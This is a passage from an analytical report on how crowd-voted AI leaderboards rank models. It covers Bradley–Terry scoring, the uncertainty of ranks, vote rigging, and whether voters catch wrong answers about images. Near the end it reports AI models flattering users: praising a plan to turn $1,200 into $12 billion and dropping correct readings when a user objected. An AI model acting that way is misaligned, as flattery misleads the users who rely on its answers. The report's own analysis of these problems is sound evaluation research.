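OpenAI's GPT-4 broke this assumption in 2023. Its public interface switched from the March version to the June version on 27 June, and Chatbot Arena had counted votes for both as votes for one model. When LMSYS separated them, the March version had 1201 points and the June version 1152, a gap that implies the March version would win about 57% of the time. LMSYS wasn't sure why. Users might have preferred the March version, but the voters might also have changed over the summer, and the March version had never been compared with the models that joined after July. LMSYS put it back on the site, where it collected 1,000 new votes and did as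 well as before, which makes the last two explanations less likely. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the vision score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 using only votes cast on or after 1 July.

A chain of opponents also has to link every model to every other. If the models in one group had faced only each other, the votes could be used to rank them within the group but not against the other models on the leaderboard. A model that had won every battle would also be a problem, since no finite score is high enough to fit a perfect record.

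Finally, whether a battle is included in the data must not depend on its result. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual theory assumes pairs are chosen independently of the competitors' strengths. A site that retires weak models, or a developer that publishes only its best variant, breaks this kind of condition, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues.

### Three models on one scale

Even with perfect data, a single strength per model may be too simple. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to about 70 points, so A is about 70 points above B and 141 above C. The odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to one, so the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even though the two were never compared directly.

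Now suppose that A and C meet 100 times and split the battles evenly. No three scores can reproduce all three results. The best fit puts A 23 points above B and B 23 points above C.

| Pair | Share of battles the first model won | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 53% |
| B and C | 60% | 53% |
| A and C | 50% | 57% |

The prediction is off by seven percentage points for every pair, and a reader can't tell this from the scores alone. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with so few votes, because a misfit this large would occur only about one time in fifty if a single scale were correct.

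The scores now also depend on how often each pair met. If A and C had met only 10 times and split those battles evenly, the fit would put them 117 points apart. If they had split 1,000 battles evenly, the gap would be 7 points. Weighting every pair equally, as Arena tries to do, is a reasonable convention and gives a gap of 47 points in both cases, but a different weighting would give a different gap.

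The choice of opponents can even change the models' order. When every pair has equal weight, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks models by their average win rate against all the others. That average is 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C. If two more models that perform exactly like C are added, A's average falls to 52.5% and B's rises to 55%. B then ranks first, although voters' preferences haven't changed and A still beats B in 60 out of 100 battles.

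### How preferences can go in circles

Preferences are transitive if people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry model has a stronger requirement: A's lead over C must be at least as large as A's lead over B and B's lead over C. The even split between A and C breaks this rule. If C beat A, preferences would form a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of methods for training models on human preferences, attributes such circles to different qualities deciding different comparisons. For example, voters may prefer the livelier of two equally accurate descriptions of a photograph, but accuracy decides the vote when one description mentions a dog that isn't in the picture.

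A circle can also arise when every voter is consistent. Suppose that a third of the prompts are about charts, a third are requests for jokes and a third are photographs of plants. On charts, everyone ranks A first, B second and C third. On jokes the order is B, C, A, and on plants it is C, A, B. Over all the prompts, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives all three models the same score, even though A is the best choice for someone who wants help with charts.

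The gap between two real models can vary this much between tasks. Chiang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare GPT-4 with the open model Llama 2 70B on groups of 30 text prompts. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. On the point scale, these are leads of more than 500 points and about 20 points. Both figures are rough because each group had only 30 prompts, but they are too far apart for a single gap to describe both. In image chat, Chou and colleagues found that the open model InternVL ranked much higher on caption requests than overall, and lower on coding, homework and diagrams.

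Most evidence of circular preferences comes from comparisons of text-only models. *Elo Uncovered* reports that transitivity does not consistently hold between language models, particularly when they perform similarly. This makes circles less of a problem for rankings, since the order of two nearly equal models was doubtful anyway. Circles are a good reason to distrust a 10-point gap in scores, but not a 200-point gap.

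A slightly wrong formula can also be practical because it has fewer numbers to estimate. Vision Arena had 102 models in March 2026, which makes 5,151 possible pairs, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only 101 numbers to describe them. Even if the board's 694,202 votes had been spread evenly, each pair would have had about 135, giving its win rate a margin of error of about eight percentage points. That is slightly more than the error of the fitted scores in the three-model example. A table of raw results for every pair would avoid the formula's false assumption but might predict the next battle less well.

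*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) includes a test of this kind, with models instead of people as judges. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to part of the comparisons and predicted the rest, then did the same with raw win rates for each pair. After they truncated the data to reduce inconsistencies, the scores predicted at least as well as the win rates. Operators of public arenas could run the same check on their votes. But passing it would show only that the votes are consistent, and the researchers point out that a judge who always favours longer answers can be perfectly consistent.

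Richer statistical models can keep some of the information that a single scale loses. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits each match-up into the effects of overall strength and of circles. Applied to the three models above, the basic decomposition attributes 23 of A's 70 points over B to strength and the other 47 to the circle. Between A and C, A's 47-point advantage in strength cancels out its 47-point disadvantage from the circle. Ameli's *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* adds correlations between competitors, which help to sort them into tiers of similar performance.

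Another approach is to assume several groups of voters, each with its own set of model strengths. Pairwise votes are poorly suited to this because an even split between A and C could mean that voters have no preference or that half strongly prefer each one. Most arena visitors also vote too rarely to show which group they belong to. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, pairwise choices alone cannot identify such groups, and people would have to rank at least three answers. Reka's panel, which showed raters up to four answers at once, came closer to collecting such rankings than any public arena does.

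### From scores to ranks

Arena sorts the models by score and gives each a different rank, so even a lead of a fraction of a point earns a higher rank. Next to the rank, it shows the rank spread, which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own.

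A sample leaderboard for text models in the package's documentation shows how this works. The March 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is second by score, with 1098 points and an interval from 1082 to 1114. Of the ten models listed, one has an interval entirely above that range, and four others have intervals that extend above 1082. The preview's rank spread is therefore second to sixth.

Ranks also don't show how large the gaps between models are. In the same table, the first-place model leads the second by 26 points, and the second leads the third by fewer than five. The models from fourth to seventh place are within five points of each other, so the fourth would beat the seventh in about 51% of battles. The first would beat the tenth in 59%.

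## How few votes can change a rank

A model's rank can be wrong because of chance, because its lead depends on a few unusual votes, or because some voters were careless or dishonest. Even if every vote is honest, another month of voting by the same sort of people would produce slightly different scores. The few votes that a lead depends on may also be honest, but the lead would disappear if the operator discarded them. Collecting more votes doesn't remove the careless and dishonest ones.

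### Confidence intervals

Arena prints a margin beside each score, such as 1288 ± 8. As Huang and colleagues describe, the site has calculated this margin with the bootstrap, which uses the votes already collected to imitate rerunning the vote many times with fresh visitors and seeing how far the score moves. From a record of 30,000 battles, a computer draws 30,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some battles come up two or three times, and about 37% never come up. The computer fits the Bradley–Terry model to this sample, records the scores, and repeats the process many times. The range that holds the middle 95% of a model's scores is its confidence interval.

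A formula shows what makes the interval wide or narrow. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use an approximation based on how much information a model's battles contain. If p is the model's chance of beating a given opponent, then on the usual point scale:

information = the sum, over all opponents, of battles × p × (1 − p)

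95% margin ≈ 340 / √information

An even battle adds 0.25 to the information, while a battle that the favourite wins 90% of the time adds only 0.09. Halving the margin takes four times as many battles. For a model with 2,922 even battles, the formula gives a margin of about 13 points, the same as Arena printed in March 2026 for a model with that many votes. For a model with 81,858 votes, it gives about 2 points, but Arena printed 6. The formula treats the opponents' scores as exactly known and ignores the extra weight that Arena gives to rarely matched pairs. Both simplifications probably matter more when a model has very many votes.

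The bootstrap also treats every vote as independent, but Huang and colleagues point out that one person may judge several prompts. Fifty votes from one user with settled tastes contain less information than fifty votes from fifty users, so the reported margin would be too narrow. An operator could allow for this by resampling users instead of votes. The effect is probably small in the VisionArena data, which average about two battles per user, though a few users may have voted far more often.

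### The table of 13 March 2026

The top of Arena's vision leaderboard on that date looked like this, with one heavily tested model from further down added for comparison.

| Rank | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1288 ± 8 | 13,037 | 1–4 |
| 2 | Google | 1279 ± 10 | 6,186 | 1–5 |
| 3 | OpenAI | 1278 ± 13 | 2,922 | 1–6 |
| 4 | Google | 1274 ± 8 | 12,634 | 1–6 |
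| 5 | Google | 1261 ± 9 | 10,764 | 2–10 |
| 6 | ByteDance | 1254 ± 12 | 3,076 | 3–16 |
| 9 | Google | 1248 ± 6 | 81,858 | 5–16 |

The leader's interval runs from 1280 to 1296. The next three models' intervals reach above 1280, so the leader's rank spread is first to fourth. The fifth model's interval ends at 1270, which puts it clearly behind the leader. The top four models are all clearly ahead of the seventh and everything below it. By this test, the table supports a leading group of four but no settled order within it.

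However, comparing intervals is a cautious test. Someone choosing between two models needs the margin of error on the gap between their scores. If the errors in the two scores are independent, that margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which is always less than the two margins added together.

- The leader is 14 ± 11 points ahead of the fourth model, so that order is fairly safe, although their intervals overlap slightly.
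- It is 9 ± 13 points ahead of the second model and 10 ± 15 ahead of the third, and both ranges include zero.
- The second model is 1 ± 16 points ahead of the third, which is close to a coin toss.

Based on these figures alone, there is a roughly 80% chance that the leader is the strongest of the four models. That is decent evidence, but far from the certainty that "No. 1" suggests. Even if the 10-point lead over the OpenAI model were exact, the Google model would win only 51.4% of their battles.

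The cautious test makes more sense for the table as a whole. If all 102 models were equally good, a 95% test applied to every pair would still produce well over 200 false differences.

Only the bottom two of the 102 models, both from Microsoft, have a rank spread of a single place. Ranks are least certain in the crowded middle. An xAI model in 45th place, with 1169 ± 15 points from 1,874 votes, could be anywhere from 31st to 58th.

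Arena's ranks used to reflect this uncertainty. On its table of 6 October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1241 ± 8 points and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o had 1234 ± 8, and both were ranked first. Under that rule, all four leading models in March would have shared first place. Arena now shows the uncertainty in a separate column, which a company can easily leave out of an announcement.

### What more votes can settle

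Separating closely ranked models takes many votes. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of battles, so the margin of error on the win rate has to shrink to 1.4 percentage points to confirm it. That takes about 4,600 battles between the two models. A 1-point lead, like the second model's over the third, means winning 50.14%. Confirming that would take about 460,000 battles, two-thirds as many as the whole vision leaderboard had collected by March. Nobody is going to collect that many for one pair, and it wouldn't be worth doing because users would never notice the difference.

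For new models, however, a few thousand votes make a real difference. On Arena's table of 15 February 2026, a ByteDance model was third with 1267 ± 16 points from 1,491 votes. Five days later it was fourth with 1263. By 13 March it had 3,076 votes and was sixth with 1254 ± 12. (The entry is almost certainly the same model throughout, as ByteDance had only one on the March table.) The March score was within the February interval of 1251 to 1283, but the model had dropped three places. It lost two of them to newcomers and the third to a Google model that had been four points behind.

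Since then, Arena has added many stronger models to the vision leaderboard, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in October. The March table is therefore useful as an example of how to read such tables, but it doesn't show which model is best now.

Arena's text leaderboard, which gets more votes, was just as crowded at the top in the autumn. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, shows Claude Fable 5 leading on 7 September 2026 with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. The gap is 2 ± 6 points, so the order was still uncertain after nearly 100,000 votes. In the week to 22 November, IT之家 reported that the models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other. A week later, it listed the top four scores as 1527, 1520, 1512 and 1512,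 and treated the last two as tied.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from single-model chats that had been converted into battles. It expected these votes to narrow the intervals and settle ranks sooner. It also reported that these battles involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Scores that include them are more precise, but they reflect a somewhat different mix of questions.

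### Finding the votes behind a lead

A confidence interval describes how much scores would vary if the voting were repeated many times. Huang and colleagues instead looked for the smallest number of votes already cast that an analyst could delete to change which model ranks first.

Trying every combination is impossible. There are so many ways to choose 28 votes from 29,845 that the number has 96 digits. The researchers used a shortcut instead:

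1. Fit the scores to all the votes and pick two models on either side of a boundary, such as first and second place.
2. Estimate, for every vote, how much the gap between those two models would change without it. A formula from calculus gives this directly, without a new fit for each vote.
3. Sort the votes by this estimate and mark the ones that do most to keep the leader ahead, until their combined effect is large enough to close the gap.
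4. Delete the marked votes, fit the scores again, and check that the order has really changed.

The search is approximate, but because of the last step, every reversal they report holds for the data. The search can still miss smaller sets of votes, since some votes matter only in combination. It takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

Surprising results change a model's score the most. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent nine times out of ten, a win differs from the expected result by 0.1 and a loss by 0.9, so a loss moves the score about nine times as far.

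In the best-known result, which concerns text, deleting two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. Both votes were losses for GPT-4-0125-preview against a much weaker model. The paper is inconsistent about which version led at the start, but deleting a model's losses can only raise it. One user had asked how to package Python code and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13b that broke off mid-word. The other, a student who wanted ideas for C++ projects, preferred a list from StripedHyena in which many items had little to do with C++. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it favoured GPT-4's both times.

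The Vision Arena ranking was more robust. Changing its leader required deleting 28 of 29,845 votes, or 0.09%. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the older shared ranks, in which models with overlapping confidence intervals can tie. Another model joined the first-place group only after 125 votes, or 0.42%, were deleted.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to reversing and adding votes. On 29,849 Vision Arena battles, they changed the leader by deleting 50 votes (0.17%) or reversing 25 (0.08%). Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it has roughly the same effect as deleting two votes.

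| Data | Number of votes or games | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (text) | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench (text, expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

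The two teams disagree on several of the deletion counts, and their counts for WebDev Arena differ by a factor of ten. Differences in how their programs search or handle ties probably explain this. Each count is best read as a number of deletions that is enough to change a rank, though fewer might also be enough.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues could not change Vision Arena's leader by adding votes, even with a budget of about 1,490 votes (5% of the data). This is odd, because deleting 50 votes was enough, and adding a loss to the leader's record should lower its score about as much as deleting a win. A likely reason is that the search could add each pairing and result only once. With 17 models, only 31 possible additions would hurt the leader or help the runner-up. On Chatbot Arena, which had 64 models and a closer race, nine additions were enough. The Vision Arena result is therefore poor evidence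 that extra votes can't change its leader.

### How much the worst case matters

These findings sound alarming partly because the percentages are so small. Suppose two models meet 10,000 times and one wins 5,098 battles, just enough for a statistically significant lead. Reversing 99 votes, or 1%, would overturn that lead. With a million battles, reversing 981 votes, or 0.1%, would overturn a lead that is just significant. The share shrinks as votes accumulate, although the evidence for the lead is no weaker. It is smaller still on a leaderboard, where the total includes battles between other models. In every case that Huang and colleagues examined on Chatbot Arena, the influential votes came from battles involving at least one of the two models that changed places.

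Much of the fragility comes from how close the top models are. When Huang and colleagues removed every battle of the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, they had to delete 38 of the remaining battles to change the leader, instead of two. When they removed the second to fifth models, they had to delete 63. They suggest that MT-Bench is sturdier because its judges were experts, mostly graduate students, and its 80 questions were carefully written. This may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also had only six models, which makes a clear leader more likely. The basketball results, which don't involve judges' preferences, are nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's.

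The 17 models in Vision Arena averaged about 3,500 battles each. With that many battles, deleting one win over an equal opponent would lower a model's score by about a tenth of a point, and deleting an upset win would lower it by up to twice that. The 28 deletions therefore correspond to a lead of perhaps three to six points. The margin of error on each score would have been about 12 points, so a reader who looked at the confidence intervals would already have known not to trust the order.

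The strongest objection to both studies is that accidental vote losses would not fall on exactly the votes that matter most. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Vision Arena votes, nearly 300, and repeated this 100 times. The leader never changed. On Chatbot Arena, the leader stayed in place 77 times out of 100. Random deletions mostly cancel out because they remove votes on both sides. Oyarhoseini and colleagues likewise found that a few dozen random changes hardly affected the overall order. Even 30 carefully chosen reversals left more than 99% of the pairs of models on Chatbot Arena in the same order.

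But a random 1% cut is an easy test to survive, because it moves the scores only about a tenth as far as the chance error already in the data. Even a lead well inside the margin of error will usually pass. The result therefore shows little more than that first place in Vision Arena was not an exact tie.

Ranks are harder to change when a swap requires clear statistical separation. Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted a swap only if the lower model's whole interval rose above the other's, which took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping the scores alone. For the 14th and 15th places on Vision Arena, four deletions were enough to swap the scores, and 43 were enough to separate the intervals in the reverse order. Separated intervals are a much safer basis for a claim than a difference in scores, though 43 votes is still only 0.14% of the data.

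The worst case is most relevant when someone selects votes by a rule, as an operator does whenever it filters data. Arena, for example, excluded requests for generated images from the vision scores. A filter that removes 1% of votes could change the leader if those votes favour one model. Arena could publish the scores with and without the filtered votes so readers can see the effect.

### Careless votes

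Votes that people cast without reading the answers are fairly harmless if they are completely random. Suppose model A wins 60% of careful votes against model B, and 10% of all votes are coin tosses. A's win rate falls to 59%, and its lead shrinks from about 70 points to 63. Every gap on the leaderboard shrinks similarly, but the order stays the same on average.

The order can still change where models have similar scores. Zhao, Rush and Goyal tested this on text battles in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025). According to Huang and colleagues, Zhao's team found that replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move two of the models they studied by up to five ranks. Models five ranks apart can have nearly the same score. On the March vision table, the models in 48th and 53rd place were five points apart.

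An operator can't easily tell which votes are careless. The two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena look like mistakes, but the Python user may have wanted a short answer and stopped reading before the end. Deleting every surprising vote would also remove votes from people with unusual tastes and make strong models look stronger than they are. Oyarhoseini and colleagues advise against treating influential votes as invalid. They suggest that operators respond to such votes by collecting more data on the models concerned or reporting the ranking more cautiously.

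Huang and colleagues recommend collecting better votes. Site operators could, for instance, ask people how confident they are or send specialist questions to voters who know the subject. Asking about confidence would take little effort, and the answers would fit easily into the existing formula as a weight on each vote. Sending questions to specialists would mean users no longer judged the answers to their own prompts.

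### Votes cast in bad faith

Dishonest votes do more damage than careless ones because they all push in the same direction. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studied this on the text leaderboard. Huang and colleagues summarise it as showing that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. Even false votes in battles where a model did not appear could change its rank, because all the scores depend on one another. An operator who checked only the promoted model's battles would miss those votes.

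To rig a blind vote, a voter usually needs to know which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* showed that software can recognise models by their writing, so hiding the names is a weak obstacle. A voter who can recognise the models can consistently favour one, and each vote looks like an ordinary preference.

Both studies used text battles, but image battles may be easier to rig because the vision leaderboard has fewer votes, so each false vote counts for more. New models are the most vulnerable to false votes. On the March table, about 85 extra wins would have raised the third-place OpenAI model by ten points, while the Google model with 81,858 votes would have needed more than 2,000 for the same gain.

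The study of anonymous models also proposed defences: requiring voters to identify themselves, limiting how fast they can vote, and looking for suspicious patterns. Voting without registration helped the site collect so many votes, though, and a login would drive some honest people away. A per-account speed limit does little against someone with many accounts, and pattern detection can wrongly exclude sincere voters who strongly prefer one model's style.

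Arena's founders know about the problem, since Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica, who co-wrote the original Chatbot Arena paper, also co-wrote the study that proposed these defences. The site's 2024 rule on models that give away their names does nothing against voters who recognise a model's style. Arena's changelog from late April to late October 2026 records new models and scoring changes, but no measure against false votes. An operator has good reason to keep the details of its fraud detection secret, but it could still publish how many votes it rejects and how much rejecting them changes the ranking. This would let outsiders judge the size of the problem without helping anyone to cheat.

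## Whether voters prefer correct answers about images

Even an honest voter who reads both answers carefully can pick the wrong one. A preference is a judge's choice between two answers, while an answer is correct if its claims match the image and the facts outside it. Public arenas are designed to measure preference. In slides from 2024, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction the ultimate metric. Chou and colleagues likewise stress that their image rankings measure preference, although voters may consider accuracy when they choose.

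*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses a survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries described how an AI model should behave. 49% asked for truthfulness, more than twice the share for any other quality. This leaves more doubt about whether voters can spot a correct answer than about whether they would value one.

### How the two come apart

A chart from Reka's Vibe-Eval test shows how a wrong answer can look better than the right one. The chart compares three methods, called "audiovisual", "visual" and "chance", and the user asks for a ranking from best to worst. Chance, which means random guessing, came first and audiovisual came last, the reverse of the order most people would expect. According to Padlewski and colleagues, GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Reka Core all wrongly gave the expected order, with explanations. The small open model Idefics-2 correctly replied "Chance,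 visual, audiovisual". A voter who couldn't read this type of chart would have to choose between an explained ranking that fits common sense and an unexplained one that contradicts it.

Another prompt in the same test is much easier to judge. A user pictured sitting on a giant teddy bear asked what colour their hat was. GPT-4V said black, while Claude 3 Opus described the bear and a toy bird in a red hat and reported that it could see no people. The hat was blue, so the user would immediately reject both answers, however well written they were.

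Maps fall somewhere in between. Among the questions that the top models failed, Chou and colleagues include one about which line on a transit map connects two stations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the Bullet line, GPT-4o the Midnight line and Gemini 1.5 Pro the Sunrise line. The voter has the map, but has to follow one coloured line through many crossings to find out that an answer is wrong.

### What a voter has to do to check

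To verify an answer about an image, a voter has to check each claim against the part of the image it describes. Some claims also require knowledge that isn't in the image, such as the name of a plant or how to read a circuit diagram. The voter also has to notice what the answer left out, which is harder than checking what it says.

Voters can check a caption of their own photograph in a few seconds because they already know who and what is in it. Checking a transcription of a scanned letter takes longer but needs no expertise. Checking a homework answer is harder, since the voter may have to solve the problem to know which solution is right, and a student who asked for help may be unable to do that.

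Not every voter needs to check for the votes to favour the right answer. Suppose that one answer is correct and the other is wrong but reads better. Voters who check choose the correct one, and 70% of the rest choose the one that reads better. If c is the share of voters who check, then:

share of votes for the correct answer = c + 0.3 × (1 − c)

The correct answer wins 58% of the votes if 40% of voters check, but 44% if 20% do. It needs about 29% of voters to check before it can win a majority. The same crowd could therefore rank two models correctly on captions and wrongly on homework, with equally narrow confidence intervals for both rankings.

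### Comparing voters with experts

Chou and colleagues compared the public's votes with the preferences of four PhD students. The students chose the answer they preferred in English-language battles drawn from every pairing of the 17 models, producing 516 labels. Scores fitted to these labels had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the scores from the public votes, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

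That figure is high for such a small sample. Each model appeared in about 60 of the labelled battles, so its score has a margin of error of nearly 90 points. Even experts with exactly the same tastes as the public would not have reproduced the order perfectly.

Three of the experts also labelled the same 100 battles, which allows a comparison vote by vote.

| | Agreement between users and experts | Agreement among experts |
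|---|---|---|
| Excluding ties | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Including ties | 0.56 | 0.59 |

In the first row, two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Users agreed with experts much more often than that, and with only 100 battles, their five-point shortfall could easily be chance. Experts therefore disagreed with users about as often as with each other. This is good evidence that votes on images aren't just noise.

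The agreement between users and experts is weak evidence that the votes went to correct answers, because the researchers also asked the experts for a preference and did not have anyone work out the right answer first. Agreement can be just as high when both groups are wrong. Suppose every battle had one right and one wrong answer, and users and experts each independently chose the wrong one 85% of the time. They would agree in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of battles, which is between the two figures in the first row. PhD students surely make fewer mistakes than that, but the agreement rate alone cannot rule out such a high error rate.

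The students were also judging other people's images. They probably knew more than the average visitor about physics problems, but a visitor who submits a dim photograph of their own hat knows its colour better than the students do.

### "Both bad" votes by task

Votes that reject both answers are a rough sign of where the models struggled. Chou and colleagues report the share of these votes by prompt type in battles from 2024. The middle column of the table describes the check each task would usually require.

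| Task | What the voter has to check | "Both bad" votes, Chou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | The description against the picture | 11% |
| Creative writing | Little beyond the instructions | 14% |
| Humour | Whether the explanation fits the joke | 18% |
| Reading text in the image | Each word or number against the image | 21% |
| Coding | Whether the code runs and does the job | 29% |
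| Homework | The solution, by solving the problem | 31% |

Voters rejected both answers almost three times as often on homework as on captions. The simplest explanation is that homework was harder for the models. Chou and colleagues suspect that developers had trained their models heavily on captioning, so both captions usually got the main subject right.

The true gap may be wider, because voters can reject an answer for being wrong only if they notice the error, and errors are harder to notice in homework than in captions. Some of the 69% of homework votes that weren't "both bad" must have gone to wrong solutions that looked right. The same problem affects the researchers' collection of ten images that most or all of the models failed on, including the transit map. They found these images by looking through prompts on which users had rejected both answers, so they could not find questions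 on which every model was wrong but the user was satisfied.

The rates also depend on how demanding the voters are. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* describes a "both bad" vote as a sign that neither answer met the voter's threshold, which can rise even if the answers don't change. On the text arena, the share of "both bad" votes for the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In fourteen pairs with many battles in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes in 2024 stayed flat.

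It is still reasonable to compare homework with captions over the same months, because a general rise in voters' standards would affect both, but it would be a mistake to compare the 2024 homework rate with a later one, since standards could rise in between. Across the whole text arena, "both bad" votes made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the average model in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model in May 2023.

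### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

Staff at Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, analysed 500 votes from LMArena and disagreed with 52% of them. The company concludes that voters skim for two seconds and vote for whatever looks impressive.

Its two examples are text battles in which voters chose an answer with an error. One winning answer included the claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. A voter could have worked out in a minute that the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. The other winning answer had a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

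The 52% is much harder to use because Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers looked up the facts, or how it counted ties. If no vote or review was a tie, random clicking would have produced 50% disagreement, so 52% would mean that voters did no better than chance. That is hard to believe, at least for images, because Chou and colleagues found that users and experts disagreed on 28% of image battles when ties were excluded. With ties included, users and experts disagreed on 44%, and the experts disagreed among themselves on 41%. If Surge AI counted ties, most of its 52% could be ordinary disagreement between careful people. Without a second reviewer for each vote, the company can't separate voters' mistakes from differences in taste.

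Surge AI also stands to gain from the criticism, because it now runs a competing leaderboard, Antidote, on which paid specialists judge the answers. It has also run blind preference tests for AI companies, including one on 1,276 tasks in which raters preferred Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This interest doesn't make its examples wrong, but it is a reason to want to see the method behind the percentage before trusting it.

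### Invented details and flattery

Checking the facts in an answer can take much longer than reading it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* checked factual claims in a random sample of 50 conversations between people and chat models. It allowed up to 30 minutes per claim and treated a claim as probably unsubstantiated if no reputable source was found in that time. Few volunteers on a public website would spend that long, so many invented details probably go unnoticed.

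*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) argues more optimistically that voters implicitly assess factuality, and that a vote against an answer often reflects an invented fact. This is plausible when voters notice the invention, as the user in the teddy bear example would have if an answer had mentioned a black hat. But most voters can't tell a made-up date for a painting or a wrong Latin name for a mushroom from the real one, so the argument doesn't extend to errors like these.

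Organisers of image studies evidently expect raters to miss some fabricated details, because they warn raters about them. In the caption comparison for *MONET* (2026), a dataset of images with descriptions, the instructions told raters that longer captions "may sound detailed but include fabricated content". *CapArena* (2025) ran blind battles between detailed captions, with graduate students in language processing as the judges. Its criteria, which *RubiCap* (2026) reprints in a prompt for a model judge, call for a significant penalty when a caption mentions something that clearly isn't in the image. They also suggest imagining that a visually impaired person has asked for the description, which is a useful test because such a person couldn't catch an invented object. Visitors to a public arena get no such instructions, and an operator could measure the instructions' effect by showing them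 to half of its voters.

Users may also vote for a wrong answer because it flatters them. When one model rated a logo 8 out of 10 and another rated it 3, the logo's designer had an obvious reason to prefer the first model. A model can also flatter a user by backing down. In the dashboard conversation, both models dropped their readings of the engine speed as soon as the user objected. If the user had been mistaken, a model that kept to the correct figure would have risked losing the vote.

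The evidence that flattery wins votes is weak. Surge AI describes a battle in which a user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer called this a thrilling challenge and supplied a plan, while the losing one explained that it was impossible. The company also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's pursuit of a high arena rank helped make ChatGPT excessively flattering in 2025. A single battle chosen by a competitor can't show how often this happens, and a developer's belief that flattery wins votes doesn't prove it. A proper experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could take pairs of answers that give the same honest assessment of a user's drawing, add undeserved praise to one of them at random, and see whether it wins more than half the time.

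### How voters treat refusals

Sometimes a model is right not to answer, because the request is harmful or the photograph is too blurred to read. If one model says it can't read a number and the other guesses confidently, the voter has to decide which response is better.

In text battles, voters rarely preferred refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to find refusals in nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

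| Type of response | Wins, all battles | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Refusal because of missing ability or information | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers won less than half the time, presumably because many battles had no winner. Voters were more forgiving of ethical refusals when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

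These figures don't prove that the refusals caused all those lost votes. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch made no adjustment for other causes. Weak models may refuse more often, and would have lost many of those battles anyway. Some refusals were also mistaken, as when a model claims it can't do something it can.

Kireyev came closer to measuring the causal effect of refusals by using the randomness in models' replies. The same model, given nearly the same prompt, sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so he compared how often users sent another message in each case. He did not compare their votes. In seven of the 13 sets of conversations that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, he found no clear effect. Users do seem to dislike refusals, but perhaps less than the win rates suggest.

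How a model refuses also matters. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Compared with a flat refusal, giving general information without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half. People's reasons for asking had almost no effect on reactions.

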